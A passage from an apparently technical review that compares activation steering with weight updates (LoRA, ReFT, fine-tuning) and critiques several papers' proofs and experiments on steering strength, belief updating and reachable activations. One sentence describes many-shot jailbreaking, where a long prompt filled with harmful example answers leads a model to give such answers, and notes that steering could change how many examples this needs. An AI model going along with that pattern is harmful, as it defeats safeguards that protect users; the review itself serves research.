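W_down = λ xᵀc / ‖x‖²

But this matrix contains both x and c, so it changes with every query. They have proved that each input has its own LoRA, but not that one LoRA works for all inputs. Their construction is the same as the token patch of Dherin and colleagues, written with rows instead of columns. Elsewhere in the paper, Kang and colleagues even count this dependence on the input as an advantage, noting that their W_down varies with the activation while LoRA's stays fixed.

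The static version of the theorem is false. GPT-2 could produce the same c for two queries whose activations are x and 2x. Adaptive steering would then add the same vector to both, but any fixed LoRA would add twice as much to the second as to the first.

The converse proof has a similar gap, because Kang and colleagues construct an E that depends on the input. Setting E = W_up and having the small model output xW_down repairs this for a single layer. But the small model would have to predict the large model's activation x from the query, and the same c has to be used at every layer, whereas LoRA computes new coefficients at each one. At equal rank, the two methods can still move an activation at one layer in the same set of directions.

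The experiment doesn't test the theorem either, because it doesn't compare the two methods at equal rank. LoRA had rank 8, while the adaptive vectors passed through a bottleneck of 768 and came from a trained model with 137 million parameters. On LLaMA3-8B, the adaptive vectors scored 62.1% on 20 tasks used in training and 63.4% on five new tasks, compared with 56.0% and 52.0% for LoRA. These results suggest that steering that adapts to the query can be very effective.

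Kang and colleagues also argue that adaptive vectors can do everything a prefix can, but their argument doesn't establish this. They drop the softmax and expand attention into a sum, in which one term has the form of a prefix's contribution. In that term, a single vector has to supply both the key and the value, while a prefix can have many keys and values, all set separately. The sum also contains six other terms, which aren't necessarily zero.

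The second proof concerns steering through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that selects which features to strengthen or weaken at each token. For an activation x, the adapter computes z = W_a x + b_a. It sets every entry of z between −τ and τ to zero, moves the others towards zero by τ, and multiplies the result by the autoencoder's decoder matrix W_dec to get the vector it adds to x.

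As long as no entry of z crosses a threshold, this correction is a linear function plus a constant. Ferrao and colleagues write the steered activation as

(I + A[x])x + c[x],  with A[x] = W_dec M[x] W_a

where M[x] is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. If the next step multiplies by W, steering has the same effect as adding WA[x] to W and Wc[x] to the bias. The rank of this weight change is at most the number of active features.

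Suppose there is one feature, with direction v, its z is the first coordinate x₁, and τ = 1. When x₁ is above 1, the adapter adds x₁v − v (2v at x₁ = 3 and 4v at x₁ = 5), which is a rank-one LoRA plus a change in bias. Below −1 it adds x₁v + v, which is the same LoRA with a different bias, and between −1 and 1 it adds nothing. One weight update therefore covers a whole region of inputs, which is better than needing one update per token. But no single update covers all the regions, and the real adapters had roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features available.

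Ferrao and colleagues also assume that the network has no residual connection. In a real transformer, the steered activation goes to every later layer as well as to the next matrix, so changing one matrix doesn't reproduce the effect.

They conclude from the containment that steering inherits published guarantees about how much LoRA can express. This doesn't follow. If every steering update is some LoRA update, then steering can do at most what LoRA can, but it inherits a guarantee only if it can also produce every LoRA update that the guarantee relies on. They do acknowledge that a single-layer adapter is a constrained case, because it can't distinguish texts that lead to the same activation at that layer.

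Their experiments show how two methods can meet the same training goal with different functions. They trained the adapter on pairs of answers, one of which a reward model had rated higher, and compared it with a fully fine-tuned model. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the adapter reached a lower loss on the preference data than full fine-tuning did (2.46 against 2.74). But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.7% to zero with the adapter, while full fine-tuning raised it to 77.8%.

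### Representation fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues introduced representation fine-tuning (ReFT) in 2024. The function it trains can combine a constant vector with a low-rank matrix. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, give its formula for an activation y as

y → y + Rᵀ(Wy + b − Ry)

R and W are r × d matrices, and b has r entries. The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, so they pick out r directions in activation space. Ry is the activation's current position along those directions, and Wy + b is its target position. ReFT multiplies the difference by Rᵀ and adds the result to the activation, which leaves everything outside the r directions unchanged.

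For instance, let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 3. For y = (2, 5), the current position is 2 and the target is 5 + 3 = 8, so the result is (8, 5).

Two settings of W connect ReFT to other interventions:

- If W = R, the formula reduces to y + Rᵀb, which is an ordinary steering vector.
- If W = 0, ReFT replaces the position along the chosen directions with the constant b, whatever it was before. This is a partial version of the patching that Hendel and colleagues used.

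Other choices of W make the shift depend on the activation. If y is the output of an MLP whose last matrix is W₂, so that y = W₂s, ReFT adds

Rᵀ(W − R)W₂s + Rᵀb

This is exactly a LoRA update to W₂ with B = Rᵀ and A = (W − R)W₂, together with a bias change of Rᵀb. The equivalence holds for every input if ReFT acts at every token. Trained steering and PEFT are therefore the same at this point in the network, except that ReFT's edit can depend only on the output of W₂. If W₂ = (1, 1), the hidden values (1, −1) give an output of zero, so ReFT can't distinguish them from (0, 0), but a LoRA on W₂ with A = (1, 0) can.

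According to Adila and Cooper, ReFT can match LoRA's performance with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. But Wu's group normally applied ReFT at selected layers and token positions, whereas a weight update acts at every token.

### Matching small weight updates in a gated MLP

If steering at one point can reproduce a weight update, the best place to steer should be where it can reproduce the most. Adila and colleagues use this idea to choose the place. They start with the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

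MLP(h) = W_d s,  with s = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write a_g for W_g h and a_u for W_u h. If one adds a small vector Δh to the input h, the output changes by approximately

W_d[(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If one instead makes small changes to the three weight matrices, the output changes by approximately

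(ΔW_d)s + W_d[(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Both formulas omit products of two or more small changes. The brackets have the same form, and they agree if W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. A single Δh has to satisfy both conditions, which may be impossible.

In a one-dimensional example where all three weights are 1 and φ leaves its input unchanged, the MLP outputs h². At h = 2 the output is 4. Raising W_g and W_u by 0.05 each makes it 2.1² = 4.41, and so does steering with Δh = 0.1. At h = 4, the same weight change gives 4.2² = 17.64, but the same steering vector gives 4.1² = 16.81. To match the weight change at every h, Δh would have to be 0.05h, which is not constant. The equivalence is therefore local, and the two match as functions only if the steering can vary with the activation.

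Steering before the MLP also has no counterpart to the term (ΔW_d)s. It can change the MLP's output only within the range of W_d. For example, if W_d always outputs zero in the second coordinate, changing W_d can make that coordinate nonzero, but changing h cannot. Adding a vector after the MLP avoids this limit because the vector can equal any change in the output.

Adila and colleagues steer after the skip connection, where the MLP's output has rejoined the residual stream, and call this post-block steering. They argue that steering the MLP's output misses much of what fine-tuning changes, because that output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output in a Llama model. This is weak support, because the magnitude of an output doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed it.

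The paper's appendix gives a better reason. If the added vector can be anything, the two places are interchangeable, for the same reason as in the bias identity. They differ only when the vector is a function of the activation at that point. A function placed on the MLP's output can depend only on that output, while one placed after the skip connection can also depend on what attention and earlier layers contributed. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the function on the MLP's output can add only a constant.

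Post-block steering isn't always the more powerful of the two, however. Once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, a linear function may be unable to separate them again. Adila and colleagues calculate the smallest relative error with which a linear edit after the block can imitate a linear edit of the MLP's output:

Σ_i (σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²) sin²θ_i

The target edit varies across tokens in several independent patterns with sizes σ_i, and θ_i is the angle between pattern i and the patterns in the block's output. If the sizes are 3 and 1 and the angles are 0° and 90°, the error is (9·0 + 1·1)/10, or 10%. The error is small when the MLP roughly preserves which tokens are similar to one another.

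### What steering and weight updates can each express

A small-change match doesn't make the two methods equivalent, and Adila and colleagues prove that they aren't. They consider a simplified block x + W₂F(x), where F is everything in the MLP before its last matrix. Fine-tuning changes W₂, and steering multiplies the whole output by a matrix I + D:

(I + D)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))

If D = 0, fine-tuning leaves x unchanged and can change only what is added to it. If ΔW = 0, steering has to change x and W₂F(x) together. Using both can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

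A one-dimensional example with W₂ = 1 and F(x) = max(0, x) shows that fine-tuning and steering together can match a target that neither can match alone. The target is 2x + F(x), which is −2 at x = −1 and 3 at x = 1. Fine-tuning gives x + αF(x), which is always −1 at x = −1. Steering gives β(x + F(x)), which matches the target at x = −1 only if β = 2, and then it gives 4 at x = 1. Halving W₂ and doubling the output gives 2(x + F(x)/2), which equals the target everywhere.

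The proposition contradicts the view that steering is a restricted weight update, but its scope is narrow. "Steering" here means applying a matrix to the activation, and adding a constant vector would still be a bias update. "Fine-tuning" means changing only the last matrix of one MLP, with F fixed, whereas full fine-tuning also changes F and all the other layers.

If one can change the later layers, this steering can also be turned into weight updates, provided that I + D is invertible and normalisation is ignored. Instead of steering the residual stream, one multiplies every later matrix that reads from it by I + D, and multiplies whatever later layers write to it by the inverse of I + D. The model then computes the same outputs, for the same reason that rotating the residual stream and compensating for it changes nothing. If D has low rank, so do all these weight changes. Normalisation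 breaks the match because the steered and unsteered activations have different lengths, so the model would rescale them differently. Given this construction, the proposition shows only that a single adapter after one block can replace coordinated changes to many matrices.

### Results against fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT

For their experiments, Adila and colleagues added an adapter after every block:

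h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

W₁ reduces the activation to r dimensions, and W₂ maps it back. In the main tests r was 8 and φ was the identity, so the adapter was linear. They trained it on six datasets covering common-sense reasoning, mathematics and the evaluation of long nested lists (ListOps). They also trained a version that adds just one constant vector per layer. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

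| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT, rank 8 | Post-block steering, rank 8 | Post-block steering, rank 1 | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

In these models, the rank-8 adapter trained only 0.04% of the parameters, about a tenth of what LoRA trained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three of the datasets. On average in that model, LoRA scored 0.1 points above full fine-tuning, one vector per layer scored 1.7 points below it, and ReFT scored 2.8 points below it.

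These results are strong for such a small adapter, but they don't support the abstract's claim that it consistently beats LoRA. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA was ahead. On Gemma, LoRA's whole deficit comes from ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning and varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.3). On the other five datasets, LoRA's average was slightly better than that of either full fine-tuning or the adapter.

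The small gaps between full fine-tuning and the other methods are also less certain than they look. Adila and colleagues averaged the other methods' scores over five runs but ran full fine-tuning only once, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. One of the mathematics tests has only 254 questions, so each question is worth 0.4 points.

Adila and colleagues have also published two versions of the headline figure. The March 2026 preprint gives a gap of 0.2–0.9%, which agrees with its tables, but the abstract at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 0.4–1.5%. It isn't clear which is current, since a conference abstract can keep the wording of an earlier submission. The wider range is safer to quote, and the conclusion is much the same with either.

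The advantage over ReFT may have little to do with where each method intervenes. Adila and Cooper described ReFT as editing the MLP's output, but the later paper says that work on ReFT found by trial and error that the residual stream was a good place to intervene. In the comparison, ReFT acted at every layer but only at selected tokens of the prompt, and its rows had to be perpendicular. Either restriction could explain part of the gap.

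A test on instruction-following also suggests that the place of intervention matters little. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and had its answers judged against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of comparisons, the linear adapter 11.0%, ReFT at the same size 11.0% and the better of two LoRAs 10.5%. The standard errors were about 0.5 points, so the methods are hard to tell apart on this test. The results were clearer for reinforcement learning on GSM8K, where the adapters raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 10.2% to over 84% and LoRA raised it to 81.5%.

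The version with one vector per layer is the closest to ordinary steering, and by the bias identity it is a form of bias-only training. It came within 1.7 to 4.7 points of full fine-tuning, so constant shifts account for much of what the models learned on these tasks. Most of the remaining gap closed when the shift could depend on the activation. But the rank-one adapter did slightly worse than the constant vector on Llama 3.2 1B, so making the shift depend on the input doesn't guarantee an improvement on its own.

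A comparison with LoFiT, an earlier method that trains vectors at the attention heads, is a cleaner test of where to steer, because both methods add constants and they used the same number of parameters. The vectors after each block did much better than LoFiT on the two Llama models and slightly worse on Gemma and Qwen, so the best place to steer seems to depend on the model. However, most of LoFiT's deficit on Llama 3.1 8B came from one two-choice dataset, where it scored 48.7%, about as well as guessing.

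Adila and colleagues also trained a LoRA and an adapter together, to test whether the two are complementary in practice, as in their proposition. At first both learned much the same shift. The researchers then forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to the LoRA's output, and the combination beat each part alone in six of nine tests. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the combination, did better than it in three of the nine tests and equally well in one. In the other five, the combination scored higher by at most 0.6 points. These gains are too small to establish that steering and weight updates are complementary in a trained model.

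Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link between the methods holds only for small changes, and that their experiments don't separate the effects of steering after the block and steering at every layer. The success of their linear adapters doesn't support the small-change analysis, although they say it does, because they trained the adapters to give correct answers, not to reproduce a weight update. In an earlier, more direct test, Adila and Cooper recorded how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations at each layer and replaced those shifts with the best linear function of the activation. The resulting output probabilities were no closer to the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were, and were often slightly further away.

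## The view that the methods differ inside but act alike on behaviour

The comparisons so far have been between formulas or between activations. Bigelow and colleagues look for a match in the answers a model gives. In their account, worked examples in a prompt and steering vectors both change the model's belief in a latent concept, for example that it should answer as a psychopath would. A belief here is a probability estimated from the model's answers, so the account can be right even if the two methods work quite differently inside the model.

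### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Let c be the concept, c′ its absence and x the prompt. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so L = 0 means a probability of 50%.

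Suppose the prompt contains N examples that all fit the concept. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier work on long prompts found that a model's error on the nth example shrinks roughly as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the evidence accumulates at this slower rate:

Σ A/n^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

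For steering, they assume that the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h + k. Adding m·v to h gives

w·(h + m·v) + k = (w·h + k) + m(w·v)

The number w·v is the same for every text. If we call it a, steering adds a·m to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. With b for the prior log-odds before steering, the whole model is

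log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Take b = −4 and let the evidence be √N. The probability of the behaviour is then 1.8% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 98% with 64. Steering worth +2 moves the halfway point from 16 examples to four, because −4 + 2 + √4 = 0. Steering worth −2 moves it to 36. In general, the behaviour reaches 50% at

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The same +2 in log-odds raises the probability by ten percentage points with no examples, by 38 points with 16 examples and by less than two points with 64. Sudden transitions occur, on this account, because the log-odds change smoothly but the probability changes quickly only near the halfway point. A steering vector therefore isn't worth a fixed number of examples. Starting from an empty prompt, four examples supply the same +2, but reaching the halfway point takes 12 fewer examples with the vector.

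### Tests on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets of 1,000 questions each. Each question gives a statement and asks the model to answer Yes or No to whether it would say it. Three datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is Yes for only half of the questions, so a vector that merely made the model say Yes more often would not make its answers match the persona's more often.

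They put between zero and 128 answered questions in the prompt and added a difference-in-means vector at one layer. For each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 values of N, they averaged the model's probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They then left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the remaining averages, and predicted the ones left out. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and held-out averages.

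| Test | All held-out averages | Halfway point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment labels with their meanings swapped | 0.96 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples, but the formula still fitted it.

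The results support additivity. One value of γ fit the learning curves at all steering strengths, which would not happen if steering also changed how much the model learned from each example. Positive steering moved the whole curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering moved it towards more. Near the halfway point, a small change in steering strength or the number of examples switched the model from mostly rejecting the persona to mostly adopting it. Modest steering could therefore greatly change how many examples are needed for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts giving them too.

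A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach than it sounds, though. The measured probabilities have long plateaus near 1, so another S-shaped formula with the transition in the right place might fit nearly as well. Most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit. Each combination of dataset and model also needs its own four constants, so the formula can't predict how a new persona will respond. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data, and averages don't show whether a vector shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt.

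The choice of yes/no questions also favours the account. An intervention can only raise or lower a single number, the log-odds of one answer against the other. In open-ended text, a prompt and a vector could produce the persona in different ways or cause different mistakes, and a yes/no score would miss this. We also can't infer from the score whether a model that endorses psychopathic statements would behave like a psychopath in a longer task.

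One can even derive the S-shaped response to steering without any notion of belief, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, do for a simplified model. The model multiplies an activation h by a matrix to get a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If w_Yes and w_No are the matrix rows for the two answers, steering gives

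log [p(Yes) / p(No)] = (w_Yes − w_No)·h + m(w_Yes − w_No)·v

This is linear in m, so the probability follows an S-curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when a concept covers many tokens, its total probability also rises along an S-curve. Most of the individual tokens first gain probability, then lose it to a few others. In their experiments on language models, with concepts such as joy and evil, the curves for the whole concept were also mostly S-shaped. The S-curve is therefore weak evidence for belief updating, because softmax alone produces it when the later layers respond roughly linearly. Better evidence is that the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds.

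### Where the additive formula fails

According to the formula, stronger steering should push the probability closer to zero or one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the S-curve held for strengths up to 3 in either direction on the first three personas and up to 1.5 on the two nihilist ones. At much larger strengths, which differed between datasets, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained enough examples to make the persona almost certain without steering. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the failure to activations leaving the region where the model represents the concept linearly.

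Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result that suggests why the figure is 50%. A transformer normalises the residual stream before it computes token scores. When one steers every position, increasing m makes the normalised activation depend almost entirely on v, and the output converges to the same distribution for every prompt. Suppose this distribution gives Yes a probability of 90% and No 10%. The model then gives the persona's answer with 90% probability on the half of the questions where that answer is Yes and 10% on the half where it is No, which averages 50%. The figure could therefore come from a model that strongly favours one answer whatever the question.

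Steering sometimes failed at ordinary strengths too. It typically worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether the vectors were poor or these models don't represent the concepts linearly.

### Separating preference from usefulness

A yes/no score can't distinguish an undecided model from one that no longer works. Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, measure these two conditions separately. They compare three interventions of the form (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb). These are local weight tuning, which here means training only the last matrix of one MLP, a LoRA update to the same matrix, and a steering vector in the residual stream. They multiply each change by an adjustable strength m. A LoRA update becomes W + mBA, so changing m can strengthen,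 weaken or reverse it, as with a steering vector.

For each query, they take two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. Let P₊ be the model's probability of the answer that shows the concept and P₋ its probability of the opposite answer. The two measures are

preference = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Xu and colleagues derive both measures from one assumption, that the probability of each answer is the probability of doing the task properly multiplied by the probability of leaning towards that answer. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's cancels the common factor and leaves the preference. Adding the two probabilities leaves the probability of doing the task properly, because the probabilities of leaning each way sum to one.

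Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.06 to 0.018 and P₋ from 0.02 to 0.002. The ratio rises from 3 to 9, so preference goes from 1.1 to 2.2. The sum falls from 0.08 to 0.02, so utility goes from −2.4 to −3.9. The model now leans more towards favourable reviews but is less likely to write either review.

This makes utility a rough measure, because a model that switches to one of the many other good reviews loses as much measured utility as a model that produces gibberish. The method also assumes that preference and competence are independent, which won't hold for every concept. For example, a vector for "speaks only in riddles" would affect both.

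The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the psychopathy questions, a dataset on power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The curves for all three methods had similar shapes. Near m = 0, preference rose almost linearly with m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as m moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off. A small m sometimes raised utility slightly.

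### Why strong control makes the output worse

To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary text produces activations near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. The later layers learn to handle these activations during training. Steering moves an activation along a straight line. A short move changes the preference while staying close to the surface, but a long one leaves it, and the later layers then decode the activation less reliably.

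They represent this by a validity factor D(m) between zero and one:

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the surface, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. All three can differ between positive and negative m. The formulas for the two measures are

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = β′D(m) + c′

with separately fitted constants. (This α is a slope and has nothing to do with the exponent in the belief model.) Utility has no term in m of its own because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering direction has no component along the direction for usefulness.

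Suppose m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1/2, α = 1, β′ = 5 and the other constants are zero. The preference is 0.49 at m = 0.5, 0.89 at m = 1, 1.41 at m = 2 and 1.90 at m = 6, and it never exceeds 2. Over the same range, utility falls from 4.9 to 1.6. The preference curve is nearly straight at first, as in the belief model, and bends only when validity starts to fall.

The formulas fit the data closely, usually with an R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable constants and could fit almost any smooth curve with one bend on each side. Xu and colleagues also use the decline to infer the distance from the surface, although that distance is supposed to explain the decline. A stronger test would measure how far steered activations lie from ordinary ones and use that distance to predict the loss of utility.

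Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain much the same decline without a manifold. In their simplified model, which has learned its training data perfectly, small steering in either direction raises the average prediction error in proportion to m². At large strengths, normalisation makes the vector outweigh the prompt, so the error stops rising. They found both patterns in language models. For vectors, this explanation needs fewer assumptions than the manifold one. But their proof for large strengths doesn't cover weight updates, because the shift ΔWh varies with the text however large m is.

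Xu and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted to training queries predicts the response to new ones. In the table, SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RePS is an objective that trains on preferred and rejected answers. The figures are R² for preference, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Gemma, training queries | Gemma, new queries | Qwen, training queries | Qwen, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
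| Local weights, SFT | 0.98 | −0.81 | 0.99 | −3.79 |
| Local weights, RePS | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| LoRA, SFT | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Vector, difference in means | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Vector, SFT | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A negative value means that the curve predicts worse than a horizontal line. When Xu and colleagues fitted new constants to the test queries, the formula worked well again, so the general shape carried over but the constants often did not. Local weight tuning did worst, mainly on AxBench, which had only eight test examples per concept. This is plausibly because the shift from a weight update depends on the input, unlike a vector's, as Xu and colleagues also suggest. So the methods do differ in behaviour, even though their curves have similar shapes.

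Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that the methods act alike. They designed a training objective to raise preference while keeping both matched answers probable. A language model scored the results on AxBench from 0 to 2, combining ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency. In Gemma, local weights trained with this objective scored 1.62, LoRA 1.64 and a vector 1.65. A difference-in-means vector scored only 1.06. On this test, the training objective mattered much more than whether it trained weights or a vector.

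### From a shared law to a shared mechanism

If examples and steering add up in log-odds, their effects must combine somewhere before the model answers. The residual stream is an obvious candidate, since every layer adds to it. But the effects could still arise through different computations, and two runs with matching answers can have different activations. Mishra and colleagues stress this last point when they argue that steering reaches states no prompt can produce.

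One result from Bigelow and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that both methods move activations along a single belief direction. When they recomputed the steering vector with examples already in the prompt, a single example changed its direction sharply. When they gave all the vectors the same length, those computed with examples had a weaker effect than the original. They found this counter-intuitive and have no explanation yet.

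The two-concept model also assumes that steering one concept leaves the others alone. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a language model read stories and, after each sentence, rated how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings followed paths through a low-dimensional space in which related emotions lay close together. Steering towards happiness moved the whole path, so it changed the ratings for other emotions too. A formula for happiness alone could fit the happiness ratings perfectly and still fail to predict these side effects.

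Adding a vector may not effectively change a belief, even when the belief can be read from activations. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested this in a model trained to update its beliefs about a user's preferences and make recommendations. Patching in a different belief changed the recommendations with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.77, while additive steering reached at most 0.59. Both methods worked only in layers where a classifier could read the belief.

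A more revealing test matches two interventions on their current answer and then gives the model new evidence. For a coin with an unknown bias, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, a Bayesian who started with no preference between biases moves to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to language models. They computed a vector from the difference between records of tosses with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it at the last few positions of a record. With the vector added, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B made the prediction that a real record would have produced.

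They then added 16 new tosses to the prompt without steering those positions. At most 12% of the steered shift remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, whereas 42% and 43% of the effect of a real record remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the shift in place, so the new tosses must have undone it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models re-estimate the odds from the text each time rather than keep a running count of evidence. This would explain why the steered shift faded more, since a vector adds no text for the models to use.

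Qwen3.8 27B behaved differently, retaining 40% of the steered shift and 29% of the real record's effect. This may be because most of its layers carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but Li and colleagues had no attention-only model of that size to compare it with. When they applied the vector at every position, new evidence didn't remove its effect, and the vector acted as the constant offset in the belief model. The belief model's formula therefore describes steering that stays on while the language model processes the evidence, not a vector added once.

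Prompts can fail this test too. Li and colleagues gave six models either a record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, and selected cases where both led to the same estimate. After 16 new tosses, the estimates moved by different amounts in five models. In four of these, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the record. In the fifth, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far.

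## The view that steering reaches states no prompt can produce

Mishra and colleagues argue that even when steering and a prompt lead to the same answers, the activations almost certainly differ. They reason that there are only finitely many prompts, while activations are vectors in a continuous space, so the probability that any text produces a given steered activation is zero.

### Why prompts reach so little of the space

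With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a context window of K tokens, there are finitely many possible prompts: |V| + |V|² + … + |V|^K. Each prompt gives one activation per token and layer, so prompts can reach only finitely many isolated points at a layer. Mishra and colleagues call everything between these points holes. If prompts could be arbitrarily long, the points would still be countable and have no volume, but they might not be isolated. Fractions, for example, are countable but lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

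This alone doesn't rule out a coincidence, because people usually compute steering vectors from the same model's activations rather than picking them at random. Such a vector could happen to point from one reachable activation to another. Mishra and colleagues address this with a method from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that different prompts almost surely (with probability one) give different activations.

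The method treats the model's weights θ as the variable. For two fixed prompts s and s′ with last-token activations r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ), define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

If the MLP uses a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU, h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. The proof doesn't cover MLPs that use max(0, x), which is zero on half the line and isn't analytic because it has a kink at 0.

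It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which h isn't zero. If the two prompts end in different tokens, switching off all the layers and giving those tokens different embeddings is enough. Other cases need an attention head that picks out the first token where the prompts differ. Since h is nonzero somewhere, random initial weights almost surely fall outside the set where it is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so the result still holds after training. In experiments, they compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation.

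### From prompts to steered activations

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two prompted activations with a steered one. Let r′_k be the activation at token k of a candidate prompt, and let r_i be the activation at token i of the steered run before the vector is added. The two runs coincide if

g = ‖r′_k − (r_i + v)‖² = 0

They prove that this almost surely doesn't happen for three kinds of vector.

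For a random vector v, g is analytic in the weights and v together. At v = 0, g reduces to the comparison between two prompts, which isn't zero everywhere. The random-vector case hardly needs this theory, because for given weights only finitely many vectors would move r_i onto a reachable point, and a random vector almost surely isn't one of them.

A difference in means depends on the weights, but it is a sum and difference of activations, so it is analytic too. Mishra and colleagues again construct weights for which no coincidence occurs. They assume that the sets D₊ and D₋ each contain at least two texts, with some variety in length and wording, because a coincidence can occur when each set has only one. For example, if the two texts have activations (3, 1) and (1, 0), then v = (2, 1), and adding v to the second text's activation gives (3, 1), which the first text produces. Now suppose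 D₊ has the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and D₋ has (1, 0) and (1, 2). Then v = (3, 0), which turns (1, 0) into (4, 0), and none of the four texts produces that. Some early steering methods used a single pair, but their match holds only at the token where the vector was computed.

Finally, someone could choose v = r′_k − r_i to force a match at one token. The match continues at the next token only if the difference between the two runs there also equals v, and it almost surely doesn't. If the difference is (2, 1) at the first token and (0, 3) at the next, adding (2, 1) at both removes the first difference but leaves a difference of (−2, 2) at the second.

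Hendel and colleagues patched in task vectors that also match a prompt's activations at only one token. They copied the arrow's activation from a run on a real prompt, so a prompt can produce it. But the tokens before the arrow keep their activations from a run without examples, so no single prompt produces the whole sequence of activations.

### Tests on three small models

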